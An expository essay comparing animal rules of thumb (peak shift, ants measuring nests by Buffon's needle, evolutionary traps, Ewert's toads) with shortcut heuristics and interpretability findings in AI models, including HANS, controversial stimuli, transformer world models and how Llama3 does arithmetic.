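Biologists who study courtship call any bias in how animals respond to signals a *receiver bias*, whether it comes from the sense organs, later neural processing or learning. *Endless forms of sexual selection* (Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues, 2019) argues that a receiver bias is enough to start and sustain the exaggeration of an ornament. Zebra finches may be an example. They learn from their parents what each sex looks like, and males prefer a beak colour shifted from their mother's, away from their father's. *Peak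 shift discrimination learning as a mechanism of signal evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) describes the preference that peak shift produces as directional but limited, so exaggerating a signal helps only up to a point.

### The response curve as a test of cue against rule

People often show no peak shift. After learning to tell two shades apart, they may follow a *relational rule*, such as "the darker one belongs to the first category", and do best on the most extreme examples, where the relation is easiest to see. The shape of the response curve can therefore help to distinguish a rule from a response based on similarity to the training examples. The test stimuli need to lie far from the training range, because at x = −0.3 in the calculation above, both methods produce a strong response. At −3, similarity produces almost none, while someone following the rule "further left is better"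 should still respond strongly.

In *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, Lee and Livesey (2018) showed students pictures of nine coloured circles and asked which of two artists had made each one. One artist's circles tended to be bluer and the other's greener, and the two artists' circles also differed in size. The researchers told each student to attend to either colour or size. After 120 training trials, the students classified pictures that included much more extreme colours and sizes.

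One group could use its rule on every test trial. For the other group, half the trials varied only the feature the students had not been told to watch, which made the rule hard to apply. Lee and Livesey compared the groups on the trials where the rule applied. The first group's accuracy rose towards the extremes. The second group was most accurate just beyond the training range and less accurate at the extremes, although 77 of its 89 members could still identify the correct difference between the artists.

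The evidence for that fall was weak, since its p-value was 0.037 and the threshold after correction for multiple tests was 0.033. In an unplanned analysis, Lee and Livesey then split the trials by what had happened on the previous one. The fall was clear when the rule had been hard to use on the previous trial, but when the rule had just worked, the curve looked more like the rising one. They also cite an earlier experiment with two shades of green, in which people who had missed the difference during training began the test with a peaked curve and ended it with a rising one. Both results suggest that the same person can switch between similarity and a rule, in which case an average over many trials describes neither method well.

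A response curve can rise without a rule behind it. If the response extends far enough to similar stimuli, its peak may lie outside the tested range, and the experimenter sees only the rise. Lee and Livesey checked for this by asking students how typical each picture was of the chosen artist's work. The first group gave the lowest ratings to the extreme pictures that they classified most accurately, so they were not simply mistaking them for familiar ones. The rats' responses to noise also kept rising without any relational rule in the model, so a rising curve for an intensity, such as loudness or brightness, is much weaker evidence of a rule than one for hue.

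A falling curve also has more than one possible explanation. Someone might follow a rule such as "small, but not too small", or might know the relation but doubt that it still applies to such unfamiliar pictures. And following a relational rule does not guarantee correct answers. If an artist's circles became bluer only up to a certain shade, someone who extended the rule indefinitely would eventually make mistakes that a person relying on similarity might avoid.

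### How to fool an ant that measures its nest

The ant *Leptothorax albipennis* judges a nest's size by how often it recrosses its own scent trail, a rule precise enough to yield exact predictions. Its colonies live in flat crevices in rock. In *Ants estimate area using Buffon's needle*, Mallon and Franks found that a scout always visits a possible nest more than once before it starts to move the colony there. The first visit lasts a fixed period, and on the second the ant takes a different irregular path.

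The rule works because of a result in geometry. If two paths of lengths S and L wander randomly over a floor of area A, the expected number of crossings is N = 2SL/(πA). Plus' *Number crunching ants* gives the same formula rearranged to find the area:

A = 2SL/(πN).

If the paths always have about the same length, only the number of crossings, N, varies with the nest's area, which explains why the crossings nearly doubled in a nest of half the area. If both paths are 50 centimetres long, a floor of 25 square centimetres gives about 64 crossings, and a floor half that size gives about 127.

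The formula also shows what would make the estimate wrong. If someone wiped away half of the first trail, the ant would meet only 32 crossings in the larger nest, which corresponds to 50 square centimetres. Interrupting the first visit halfway would have the same effect, unless the ant adjusts for the length of its trail. Either change could make a nest half the size the colony needs seem adequate.

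A nest's layout can cause errors even if nobody touches the trail, because the formula assumes that both paths cover the floor evenly. If the 25 square centimetres are divided into two equal rooms with a narrow doorway, the ant might walk 45 centimetres in the first room and 5 in the second, then do the reverse on its next visit. It should meet only about 23 crossings, and the nest will seem to measure 69 square centimetres. If it walks 45 centimetres in the same room on both visits and 5 in the other, it should meet about 104, and the nest will seem to measure only 15.

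Scattering other ants' scent over the floor should be an ineffective attack, because each ant's trail is specific to that individual, according to *The accuracy of Buffon's needle* (2001). Ceiling height does not enter the formula, so two cavities with equal floor areas but different volumes should get the same estimate. This omission does little harm in flat crevices. All these predictions are deduced from the formula, and they might fail for an ant that also used another cue to size.

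### Evolutionary traps

People have unintentionally built many environments in which a once-reliable cue misleads animals. Biologists call the result an *evolutionary trap*, or an *ecological trap* when the animal chooses a habitat where it survives or reproduces less well than it would elsewhere. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection and subsequent growth* (Hale, Colombo and colleagues, 2019) describes aquatic insects as perhaps the most compelling example. These insects are attracted to polarised light, whose waves vibrate mainly in one direction. Water surfaces polarise the light they reflect, but some roads and buildings reflect polarised light more strongly than streams do. Insects lay their eggs on these surfaces, and the eggs die. The cue is both exaggerated and misplaced, since there is no water. If the insects' response keeps strengthening as polarisation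 increases, a road may attract them more than the stream beside it.

The jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* is attracted to beer bottles, whose colour and contours resemble those of its mates. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* (Greggor, Clayton and colleagues, 2014) mentions bottles of different colours and textures as a remedy. Biologists call this approach *cue disarming*, and it depends on knowing which features attract the animal.

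When people cannot change a cue, they can sometimes train animals to respond to it differently. The northern quoll, an Australian marsupial predator, attacks invasive cane toads and often dies from their poison at the first encounter, before it can learn to avoid them. Researchers fed quolls small dead toads coated with a chemical that causes nausea. The quolls then avoided live toads in the wild and survived.

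An odd preference alone does not show that an animal is in a trap. Hale and colleagues could identify a harmful choice in midges only because they measured survival separately from preference. Females preferred to lay eggs in water from more heavily polluted wetlands, but their eggs and larvae survived just as well there. They showed some avoidance of salty water but still laid eggs in it, and fewer of those eggs hatched.

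These cases suggest a way to predict where a rule of thumb will fail. An investigator states the rule precisely enough to work out its answer for any input, then asks why that answer was usually right in the environment that shaped the rule. Strong polarisation indicated water because few other large surfaces produced it, and trail crossings indicate area because ants cover an undivided floor fairly evenly. The rule should fail where the cue remains but the reason for its reliability is gone. It can also fail where a new environment pushes the cue beyond its former range, or removes the cue but not the thing it indicated. Researchers now use the same reasoning to predict AI models' failures from their circuits. The prediction is only as good as the stated rule, and in most of the animal cases researchers had inferred the rule from behaviour.

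### Ewert's toads: a rule found in the brain

Jörg-Peter Ewert, a German biologist who began studying common toads in the 1960s, looked for the rule toads use to recognise prey. He placed a toad in a glass container, moved small cardboard shapes around it, and counted how often it turned towards them as if to catch prey. A narrow strip moving lengthways, like a crawling worm, drew many turns. The same strip held upright and moving sideways drew few or none. Lengthening the strip in the direction of movement made it more attractive, within limits, and lengthening it across that direction made it less attractive. The toad's cue was therefore the relation between an object's shape and its direction of movement, rather than either one alone.

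Ewert then recorded from neurons along the visual pathway. The cells that carry signals out of the eye did not separate worm-like from upright strips as the toad's behaviour did. In the *optic tectum*, a visual centre in the midbrain, he found a class of neurons that did, firing most for the worm-like strip and much less for the upright one. Other neurons, in the neighbouring *pretectal* region, responded strongly to large objects and to strips extended across their direction of movement.

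To find out what these neurons did, Ewert also electrically stimulated the toads' brains. Stimulating the tectum could make a toad turn and snap with no prey present, and stimulating the pretectal region could make it avoid something that was not there. When he destroyed the pretectal region, toads snapped at almost anything that moved, including upright strips, large objects that would normally frighten them and even their own limbs. The worm-selective neurons in the tectum also became much less selective.

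Ewert concluded that the tectum excites prey-catching and that the pretectal region normally inhibits it when an object has the wrong shape or size. This inhibition resembles the subtraction used earlier to explain peak shift, although it need not be learned. In that calculation, deleting the subtracted term raises the response to the unrewarded stimulus from 0.11 to 0.61. An intact toad errs by attacking a strip of cardboard that moves like a worm, because the cardboard satisfies its rule. A toad with the lesion makes a second kind of error by also attacking an upright strip, because it has lost the part of the mechanism that rejected it.

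## Stating rival rules and building inputs on which they disagree

Ewert varied the length and direction of his cardboard strips because he had an idea of which features might matter to a toad. An investigator can likewise start by writing down at least two rules that might explain a model's answers. Each rule must be exact enough for a person or program to work out its answer to any input. The investigator then builds *contrasting inputs*, on which the rules give different answers, and runs the model on them.

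An ordinary test is a poor substitute for inputs built to make the rules disagree. If two rules disagree on a share *d* of the test inputs, their scores can differ by at most *d*, because they give the same answers on the rest. In one well-known language task, *d* was less than 0.1%.

### Judging entailment by word overlap

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first, the *premise*, entails the second, the *hypothesis*. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A system could get this right by working out who paid whom, or just by checking that every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. Swapping the nouns in the premise makes these two methods disagree, because "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words but does not entail that the actor paid the judge.

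*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) states three heuristics of this kind. In the table, each one after the first is a special case of the one above it.

| Heuristic | Answers "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | made up of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" |
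| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" |

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" counted how often the heuristics worked in MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs. The word-overlap heuristic, which assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words, gave the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for 261. An otherwise perfect model that followed this heuristic would lose only about 0.07 percentage points of accuracy on a test with the same mix of pairs. Even the 261 exceptions were weak evidence against the heuristic, because 133 of them had a negation only in the premise, and a model could handle those with a second heuristic about negation.

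To test the heuristics, McCoy and colleagues built a set of 30,000 pairs called HANS. The heuristics give the right answer on half of the pairs and the wrong answer on the rest. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that were plausible in either order, so that a model couldn't succeed by rejecting absurd sentences.

The four systems tested on HANS were all trained on MNLI. One of them, the language model BERT, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, all four were almost always right when the heuristics gave the right answer. When the heuristics gave the wrong answer, the systems' accuracy was below 10% in most cases. Guessing would have given 50%, so the errors were systematic. People recruited online scored 76% on a sample of HANS and did about equally well whether the heuristics were right or wrong.

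Even so, word overlap only approximates what BERT was doing. BERT got 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, but 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor".

Adding 30,000 similar pairs to the training data largely fixed the problem, but this could create a new heuristic. In one experiment, the added pairs included passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses, but no passive premises that did. BERT then got every pair wrong in which a passive premise entailed its hypothesis, probably because it had learned to answer "no" to passives.

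### Newer language models

Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. In their replication, BERT scored 52% on HANS, close to the 50% that a system would get by always following word overlap. GPT-4o does not always follow that rule, but its overall score does not show which half of HANS its errors came from.

When Min and colleagues added a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell to 75%. They concluded that the diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording and made the model answer "no" more often. A bias towards "no" raises accuracy on the HANS pairs that test for reliance on word overlap, because the correct answer to those pairs is "no". *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*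 (2026) treats accuracy on those pairs as its key measure of reliance on shallow heuristics. Accuracy on the other half of HANS should be reported too, to show whether a model has only switched its bias.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested a different cue, the grammatical pattern of a sentence. They trained OLMo-2 models further on sentences that linked two names, such as a place and its country, and gave each kind of fact its own pattern. Then they put familiar pairs of names into a pattern used for another kind of fact. Sentences in every pattern meant only that the two names were related, so the right answer stayed the same. A model that had memorised the pairs should have done equally well, but the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 92% to 51%.

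The same model still scored 90% when antonyms reversed the meaning but kept the pattern. Its score fell to 22% when random words were used to fit the pattern. The paper's most striking example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is therefore not typical of these models.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models without this extra training. On sentiment classification with reworded prompts, OLMo-2-7B fell from 85% to 48% when the pattern came from elsewhere, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% both times. On an entailment task, Llama-4-Maverick fell only from 84% to 81%, so the weakness varies a good deal between models.

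### How the animal experiments correspond to tests on models

| Study of animals | Study of models |
|---|---|
| Dummy with some natural features and not others | Contrasting input |
| Lesion, such as destroying a toad's pretectal region | Ablation |
| Natural habitat | Training data |

Geirhos and colleagues ran an experiment that closely resembles the use of dummies. They made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and found that convolutional networks relied more on texture than on shape. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) cite this experiment in their review of what interpretability researchers could learn from neuroscience.

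An ethologist can visit an animal's habitat to see why a cue was reliable, and the counts of MNLI pairs similarly show why word overlap was. But the developers of many models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot count how often a heuristic would have worked or check whether the model has already seen the test. HANS has been public since 2019, so a newer model's score may partly reflect exposure to it. He and colleagues also note that "natural" behaviour is hard to define for a network, which has to learn most of what it can do, and they suggest studying the inputs a model receives in actual use.

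In other ways a model is much easier to study than an animal. Gull chicks lost interest in a patch they had seen too often, but an experimenter can give every question to a fresh copy of the same model. They can also read any activation, and can restore a part after ablating it, which Ewert could not do for a toad. However, a thousand runs of one network are evidence only about that network, much as Fabre's forty trials were evidence only about one wasp.

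### Controversial stimuli

McCoy and colleagues had to devise the templates that generated their sentence pairs. If the rival rules exist as working programs, a computer can search for inputs on which they disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, did this to find out which of nine models for recognising handwritten digits was most like human vision. Standard test images could not show which, because very different models classify nearly all of them correctly. Two models that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of the images.

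A *controversial stimulus* is an input to which two models give clearly different answers. To make an image that model A takes for a 7 and model B for a 3, Golan and colleagues maximised the score

c(x) = min{p_A(7|x), 1 − p_A(3|x), p_B(3|x), 1 − p_B(7|x)},

where p_A(7|x) is the probability, according to model A, that image x contains a 7. The score is high only if all four terms are high. If the first three are 0.9 but model B also gives a probability of 0.6 to a 7, the score is only 0.4. The search started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the score, with 0.75 as the threshold for success. It can fail, for example if both models assign the same images to each digit.

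Thirty people then judged which digits they saw in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary ones. The model that best predicted their judgements had learned what each digit looks like, and it classified an image by finding the digit that best accounted for it. Models trained only to label images mostly did worse. When the search built images to make two of these models disagree, they often confidently detected different digits in images that looked meaningless to people. On the ordinary images, though, the label-trained models predicted people's answers better than the best overall model did, so a comparison using only standard test images would have favoured the wrong models.

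Golan and colleagues describe an adversarial example as a special case of a controversial stimulus, an input on which two models disagree, with the truth taking the place of one model. Searching for an adversarial example requires knowing the correct label for every image tried, and attackers usually assume that a small enough change to an image doesn't alter its label. A search for controversial stimuli needs human judgment only at the end, because two models that disagree cannot both be right.

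Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, applied the method to four photo classifiers trained to resist small adversarial changes. They made 1,008 images with an image generator, which kept them looking like objects, and asked 60 people to choose between the labels two classifiers gave each image. Each classifier matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to target it, where chance is 50%. The other participants' majority choice predicted these choices 85% to 87% of the time.

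The method did not force this result. In a simulation where people's choices followed one of the classifiers, that classifier matched the choices about 86% to 88% of the time. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which the search had not targeted, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So some of the mismatch was specific to the targeted classifier, and some was common to all the classifiers. Their training had protected them only against small changes to ordinary photos, and these images were outside that range.

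### Taxi routes with forced detours

Sometimes a single move cannot separate two rules, so the contrasting input has to be a sequence of moves. Suppose two players drop discs into columns that each hold six. If column 3 contains two discs on one board and five on another, one more disc is legal on both boards, but two more are legal only on the first. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out that if columns were 1,000 discs high, a program that knew nothing about the board and chose columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They draw on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which applies to systems with a finite number of states. It guarantees that for any two states that really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other, though that sequence may be long.

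The main example was a set of transformers trained on routes between points in Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. A model might track its position on a coherent map, or it might have learned pieces of routes that do not fit together. The usual measures suggested a coherent map. For the model trained on shortest routes, nearly every predicted turn was legal, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, and a probe recovered the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time.

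Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones that left the destination reachable. Each turn had a fixed chance of being replaced. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Model trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

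The training routes for the first model averaged about 41 tokens. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, roughly a third of routes that long would include at least one detour. About a third of routes failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

The model trained on random walks had learned from far more varied routes and performed well, but it still didn't have a coherent map. When two different routes led to the same intersection with the same destination, it often allowed different continuations. The street map researchers reconstructed from its directions contained physically impossible streets. Occasional errors could not explain the result, because adding random errors to true routes at the model's error rate gave a map much closer to Manhattan.

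### When contrasting inputs are enough

All these tests depend on someone having thought of the right rival rules. Even the search for controversial stimuli needs two candidates to compare. HANS can expose a model's reliance on word overlap, but a model that passes may rely on another cue that nobody has suggested.

Contrasting inputs are enough to show that a model is *not* using a general algorithm. If the model reliably fails on inputs within the stated domain, this can be established without examining its internals. Contrasting inputs are also enough to check whether a repair has removed a known heuristic, provided the test includes related inputs, like the passive sentences BERT got wrong. In a very small domain, such as picking the larger of two different two-digit numbers, an investigator can test all 4,005 pairs in both orders.

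Internal analysis is necessary when a model passes every test anyone has devised, or when a failure rules out one rule without revealing the one in use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that predicted simulated planetary orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. When they fitted formulas to its answers on five samples of solar systems, they got five different laws of gravity, none of them Newton's. The model had evidently not learned a single law of gravity, but the formulas did not explain how it predicted orbits so well.

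Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside similar models. They considered two rules, one that fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions and one that calculates the gravitational force from the latest two. On an undisturbed orbit both predict the same next position. The researchers trained models that could see different numbers of past positions, and used probes to look for the quantities each rule needs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the probes scored:

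| Past positions visible | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The model that saw 100 positions also made better long-range predictions, so choosing by test score would have selected the ellipse-fitter. In principle, the two rules would disagree if something knocked a planet into a new orbit. The force rule should adjust within two observations, while an ellipse fitted to the whole history would be wrong for longer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the force-based model would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they present this as speculation. They did not alter the probed quantities inside the models to see whether the predictions changed.

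Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probes also require researchers to know in advance what to look for. Other methods of looking inside a model rely less on guessing first. For example, comparing KataGo's activations with and without a closed ring required no theory of what any part of the network computed.

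## Finding the parts that produce an answer: arithmetic in language models

Activation patching can show which parts of a network produce an answer before anyone has a theory of how they do it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used it to study whether language models solve problems such as "226 - 68 =" with a general algorithm, like the column subtraction children learn, or with answers memorised from their training data. They concluded that the models instead combine many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics". Other researchers have described much the same computation as a kind of trigonometry.

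These findings concern fairly small models that answer in one step. Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly on Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. The model had to produce the whole answer as its next token, without written working or a calculator. Larger models can often write out their working and use a calculator, so the findings do not show how those models do arithmetic in practice.

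### From a prompt to a circuit

Llama3-8B has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the prompt "226 - 68 =" is four tokens long and the answer, 158, is one. For each of the four basic operations, the researchers used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it. They kept only problems that the model answered correctly.

They paired each prompt with a random *counterfactual* prompt that has a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =", and patched its activations into the original run, one part at a time. If a part matters, 158 should become less likely or 38 more likely. They measured the effect as

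E = ½ × [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)],

where P is a probability before patching and P\* the same probability after it. Suppose that patching one part cuts the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The effect is then ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5. A part with no influence scores 0.

Both terms measure relative change, so a part can get a high score without changing the answer. If the probability of 38 rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, E is about 500, but 38 is still a very unlikely answer. The measure is useful for ranking parts, and the ranking barely changed when the researchers used the model's raw scores instead of probabilities.

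Each layer's neurons form a block called an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron). Patching every MLP and attention head at each of the four positions revealed a simple route. The first MLP adds information about each number. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, and another to numbers ending in 8. Three attention heads then copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the final position, one item each. The MLPs in the middle and late layers then do most of the computation. Addition, subtraction and division needed six heads each, and multiplication needed 20.

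To check that this circuit was enough, the researchers fixed every other part at its average activity across all arithmetic prompts. They then calculated the circuit's *faithfulness*, the share of the full model's performance that it reproduces alone:

F(c) = [NL(c) − NL(∅)] / [NL(M) − NL(∅)].

NL is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token. A *logit* is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The formula compares NL for the circuit alone (c), the whole model (M) and a model with every part fixed at its average (∅). NL(M) is always 1 here, because the researchers used only problems that the model gets right. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations.

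A circuit can have a faithfulness of 0.96 and still give the wrong answer, so the score is not the share of answers that the circuit alone gets right. Suppose that NL(∅) is 0.6 and that the circuit gives 158 a logit of 19.68 and some other number a logit of 20. Then NL(c) is 0.984 and faithfulness is 0.96, but the circuit's answer is wrong. The circuit still contained every MLP at this stage, so the score mainly showed that the model needs very few attention heads.

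To find where the answer first appears, the researchers then trained a probe at every layer and position to pick the correct answer out of 1,000 possibilities. The probes succeeded only at the final position, from about layer 16 of the model's 32. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) found a similar pattern in a version of the model trained to follow instructions. Probes for the sum improved sharply around layer 16 and were almost perfect from layer 19. Patching had already shown that the MLPs in these layers affect the answer.

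### What single neurons respond to

Nikankin and colleagues then patched the neurons in these MLPs one at a time and found that very few had a large effect. The 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness with the rest held at their average activations. That is 3,200 neurons per operation across 16 layers. Roughly 45% of each operation's neurons were unique to it.

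The researchers plotted each neuron's activity on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other, to see which problems it responded to. One neuron in layer 24 was active on subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180, which form a diagonal band on the grid. The researchers also translated each neuron's output weights into logits to see which numbers it promoted. Neurons whose activity depended on both numbers often promoted the matching results, while those that depended on only one number often seemed to provide information for later layers.

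They sorted the patterns into five types:

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | Subtractions with results from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | Subtractions with results divisible by 8 |
| Pattern | A number or the result has certain digits | Additions with a 6 in the tens place of the result |
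| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | In subtraction, promotes 0 |
| Multi-result | A division has one of a few unrelated results | 4, 5 or 7 |

These rules can answer a problem only in combination. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number with a 5 in the tens place. Then 158 gets three points, while 168, 151 and 358 get two each. The model adds up many more such contributions, of different sizes, and outputs the number with the highest total.

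The researchers automated the comparison to classify thousands of neurons. For each neuron and rule, they listed all the problems that fit the rule, such as subtractions with results from 150 to 180. They then listed the same number of problems on which the neuron was most active or, if the rule concerned the result, contributed most to the correct answer. If at least 60% of the problems appeared on both lists, they counted the neuron as following the rule. By this test, 91% of the top neurons followed at least one rule.

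The 0.6 threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. With numbers from 0 to 300 and no negative results, there are 45,451 subtractions, and about 9% of them have results from 150 to 180. A neuron that responded at random would score about 0.09 on that rule. The same neuron would score about 0.5 on the rule "the first number is even", because about half of the subtractions start with an even number, so a slight preference for even numbers would be enough to pass. Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold by estimating by hand how many neurons it misclassified, and they acknowledge that people had to think of the rules. The 91% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, and the claim depends on what happens when the neurons are removed.

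### Removing the neurons of one heuristic

If a group of neurons follows the rule "the first number is even", removing the group should lower accuracy more on problems that start with an even number than on other problems. For each rule, the researchers took 100 problems that fitted it and 100 that did not, all of which the model normally answered correctly. They set the activity of every neuron assigned to that rule to zero. For most rules, accuracy fell further on the problems that fitted. Accuracy on those problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

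So the neurons do matter for the problems that the classification links them to. But the model still got about two thirds of these problems right after they were removed, and the researchers give two reasons. Some neurons respond to only some of the problems that fit their rule, so removing them does not affect the rest. Several rules also support each answer, so the model can still give the correct number when one rule is missing.

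A second experiment tested the combination of rules. For each problem, the researchers worked out which rules it fitted and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for rules the problem did not fit. The same happened in Llama3-70B, a larger model, and in two older ones, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same neurons also do arithmetic in word problems and computer code. Llama3-8B got 75% of a set of multiplications right in symbols, 97% in Python code and 65% in word problems, but the most important neurons overlapped across the three formats. When the model solved a problem in one format but not in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected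 more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the multiplications, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. Because the copied activity already contained the right answer, the result shows only that the error had occurred by the time the signal left these neurons, not what caused it.

### Why the rules sometimes fail, and how they form

Nikankin and colleagues tested Llama3-8B on arithmetic prompts, and it got 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications. They considered two explanations for the errors. The model might have too few rules for some problems, or the rules that apply might promote the right answer too weakly.

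The researchers compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more applicable neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly lower on the wrong ones, which fits the second. This support is modest because the difference was small and the total leaves out how strongly the same neurons promoted the wrong answer. The comparison describes failures after they happen, and an investigator would need more detail to predict which problems the model will get wrong.

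To learn how the rules develop, the researchers examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, from step 23,000, when it first did reasonably well at arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000. The neurons that followed rules in the finished model took on those roles gradually. On average, they already accounted for 79% of the total contribution of rule-following neurons at each earlier point. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage, so the researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. However, the finished model got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right on these prompts, and a model that is better at arithmetic might develop differently.

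### Addition as rotation

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, an older language model, after training it on addition until it was 99.7% accurate. Inside the model they found *Fourier features*, signals that rise and fall regularly as a number increases. A signal with a period of 10, for example, has the same value for 8, 18 and 28. Signals with long periods gave the answer's approximate size, and those with short periods gave its remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. For 15 + 93, knowing that the answer is between 104 and 112 and ends in 8 is enough to identify it as 108.

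Zhou and colleagues filtered out each kind of signal, and the resulting errors were consistent with the explanation. Without the long-period signals in the MLPs, accuracy fell to 36%, and the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without the short-period signals in the attention heads, accuracy fell to 78%, and the answers were off by less than 6.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a specific method for combining such signals. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a helix. For a number a, each circle of period T supplies the pair

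cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T).

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees. For 47 + 36, the 7 is at 252 degrees and the 6 is at 216. The total is 468 degrees, which is one full turn plus 108 degrees. That is the position of 3, the last digit of 83. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so a small error would turn 83 into 82 or 84. The short-period circles correct such errors because they place neighbouring numbers far apart. Small networks trained only on modular addition, where totals wrap round as hours do on a clock, use the same method.

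To test the representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activity for a number with a reconstruction from the helix formula. The reconstruction raised the correct answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activity and 3.1 for a polynomial curve with about as many terms. The formula also worked for numbers they had not used to fit it. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, moved the two numbers to the final position, MLPs in layers 14–18 built the helix of the sum, and later MLPs converted it into an answer.

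The evidence is weakest for the rotation itself. Adding angles requires multiplication, as in the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y,

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that computation in the model. They had good evidence for what goes into the MLPs and what comes out, but not for the step between.

A model that uses this method can still make mistakes. GPT-J correctly answered 80.5% of additions of numbers below 100. When it gave a wrong number, it was too low by 10 in 46% of cases and too high by 10 in 28%. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the units added up to 10 or more, so a failure to carry probably doesn't explain them. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the problem arises when the model converts the helix into an answer, because its scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers that are 10 too high or too low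 also score well.

### Whether the two readings conflict

The two descriptions can be equivalent for a single neuron. A neuron whose activity follows a wave with a period of 10 that peaks at results ending in 8 fits Nikankin and colleagues' rule "the result ends in 8". A neuron that follows a slow wave can look like one that responds to a range of results. Their ablation cannot separate the descriptions either. If a model added by rotation, removing the neurons that respond most to results ending in 8 would also reduce accuracy most on problems with those results.

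Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, provide the best evidence that simple-looking neurons can form an organised system. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama3.1-8B that fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the neurons' outputs act like arrows on a circle, which add up to an arrow pointing at the sum. Removing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in that layer's MLP only cut accuracy to 86%, and most of the new errors were on problems where both numbers were large.

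The model also uses these neurons for questions such as "what month is six months after August?" It appears to work out 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model often answered "February". It is not obvious why rules memorised for written sums would transfer to questions about months.

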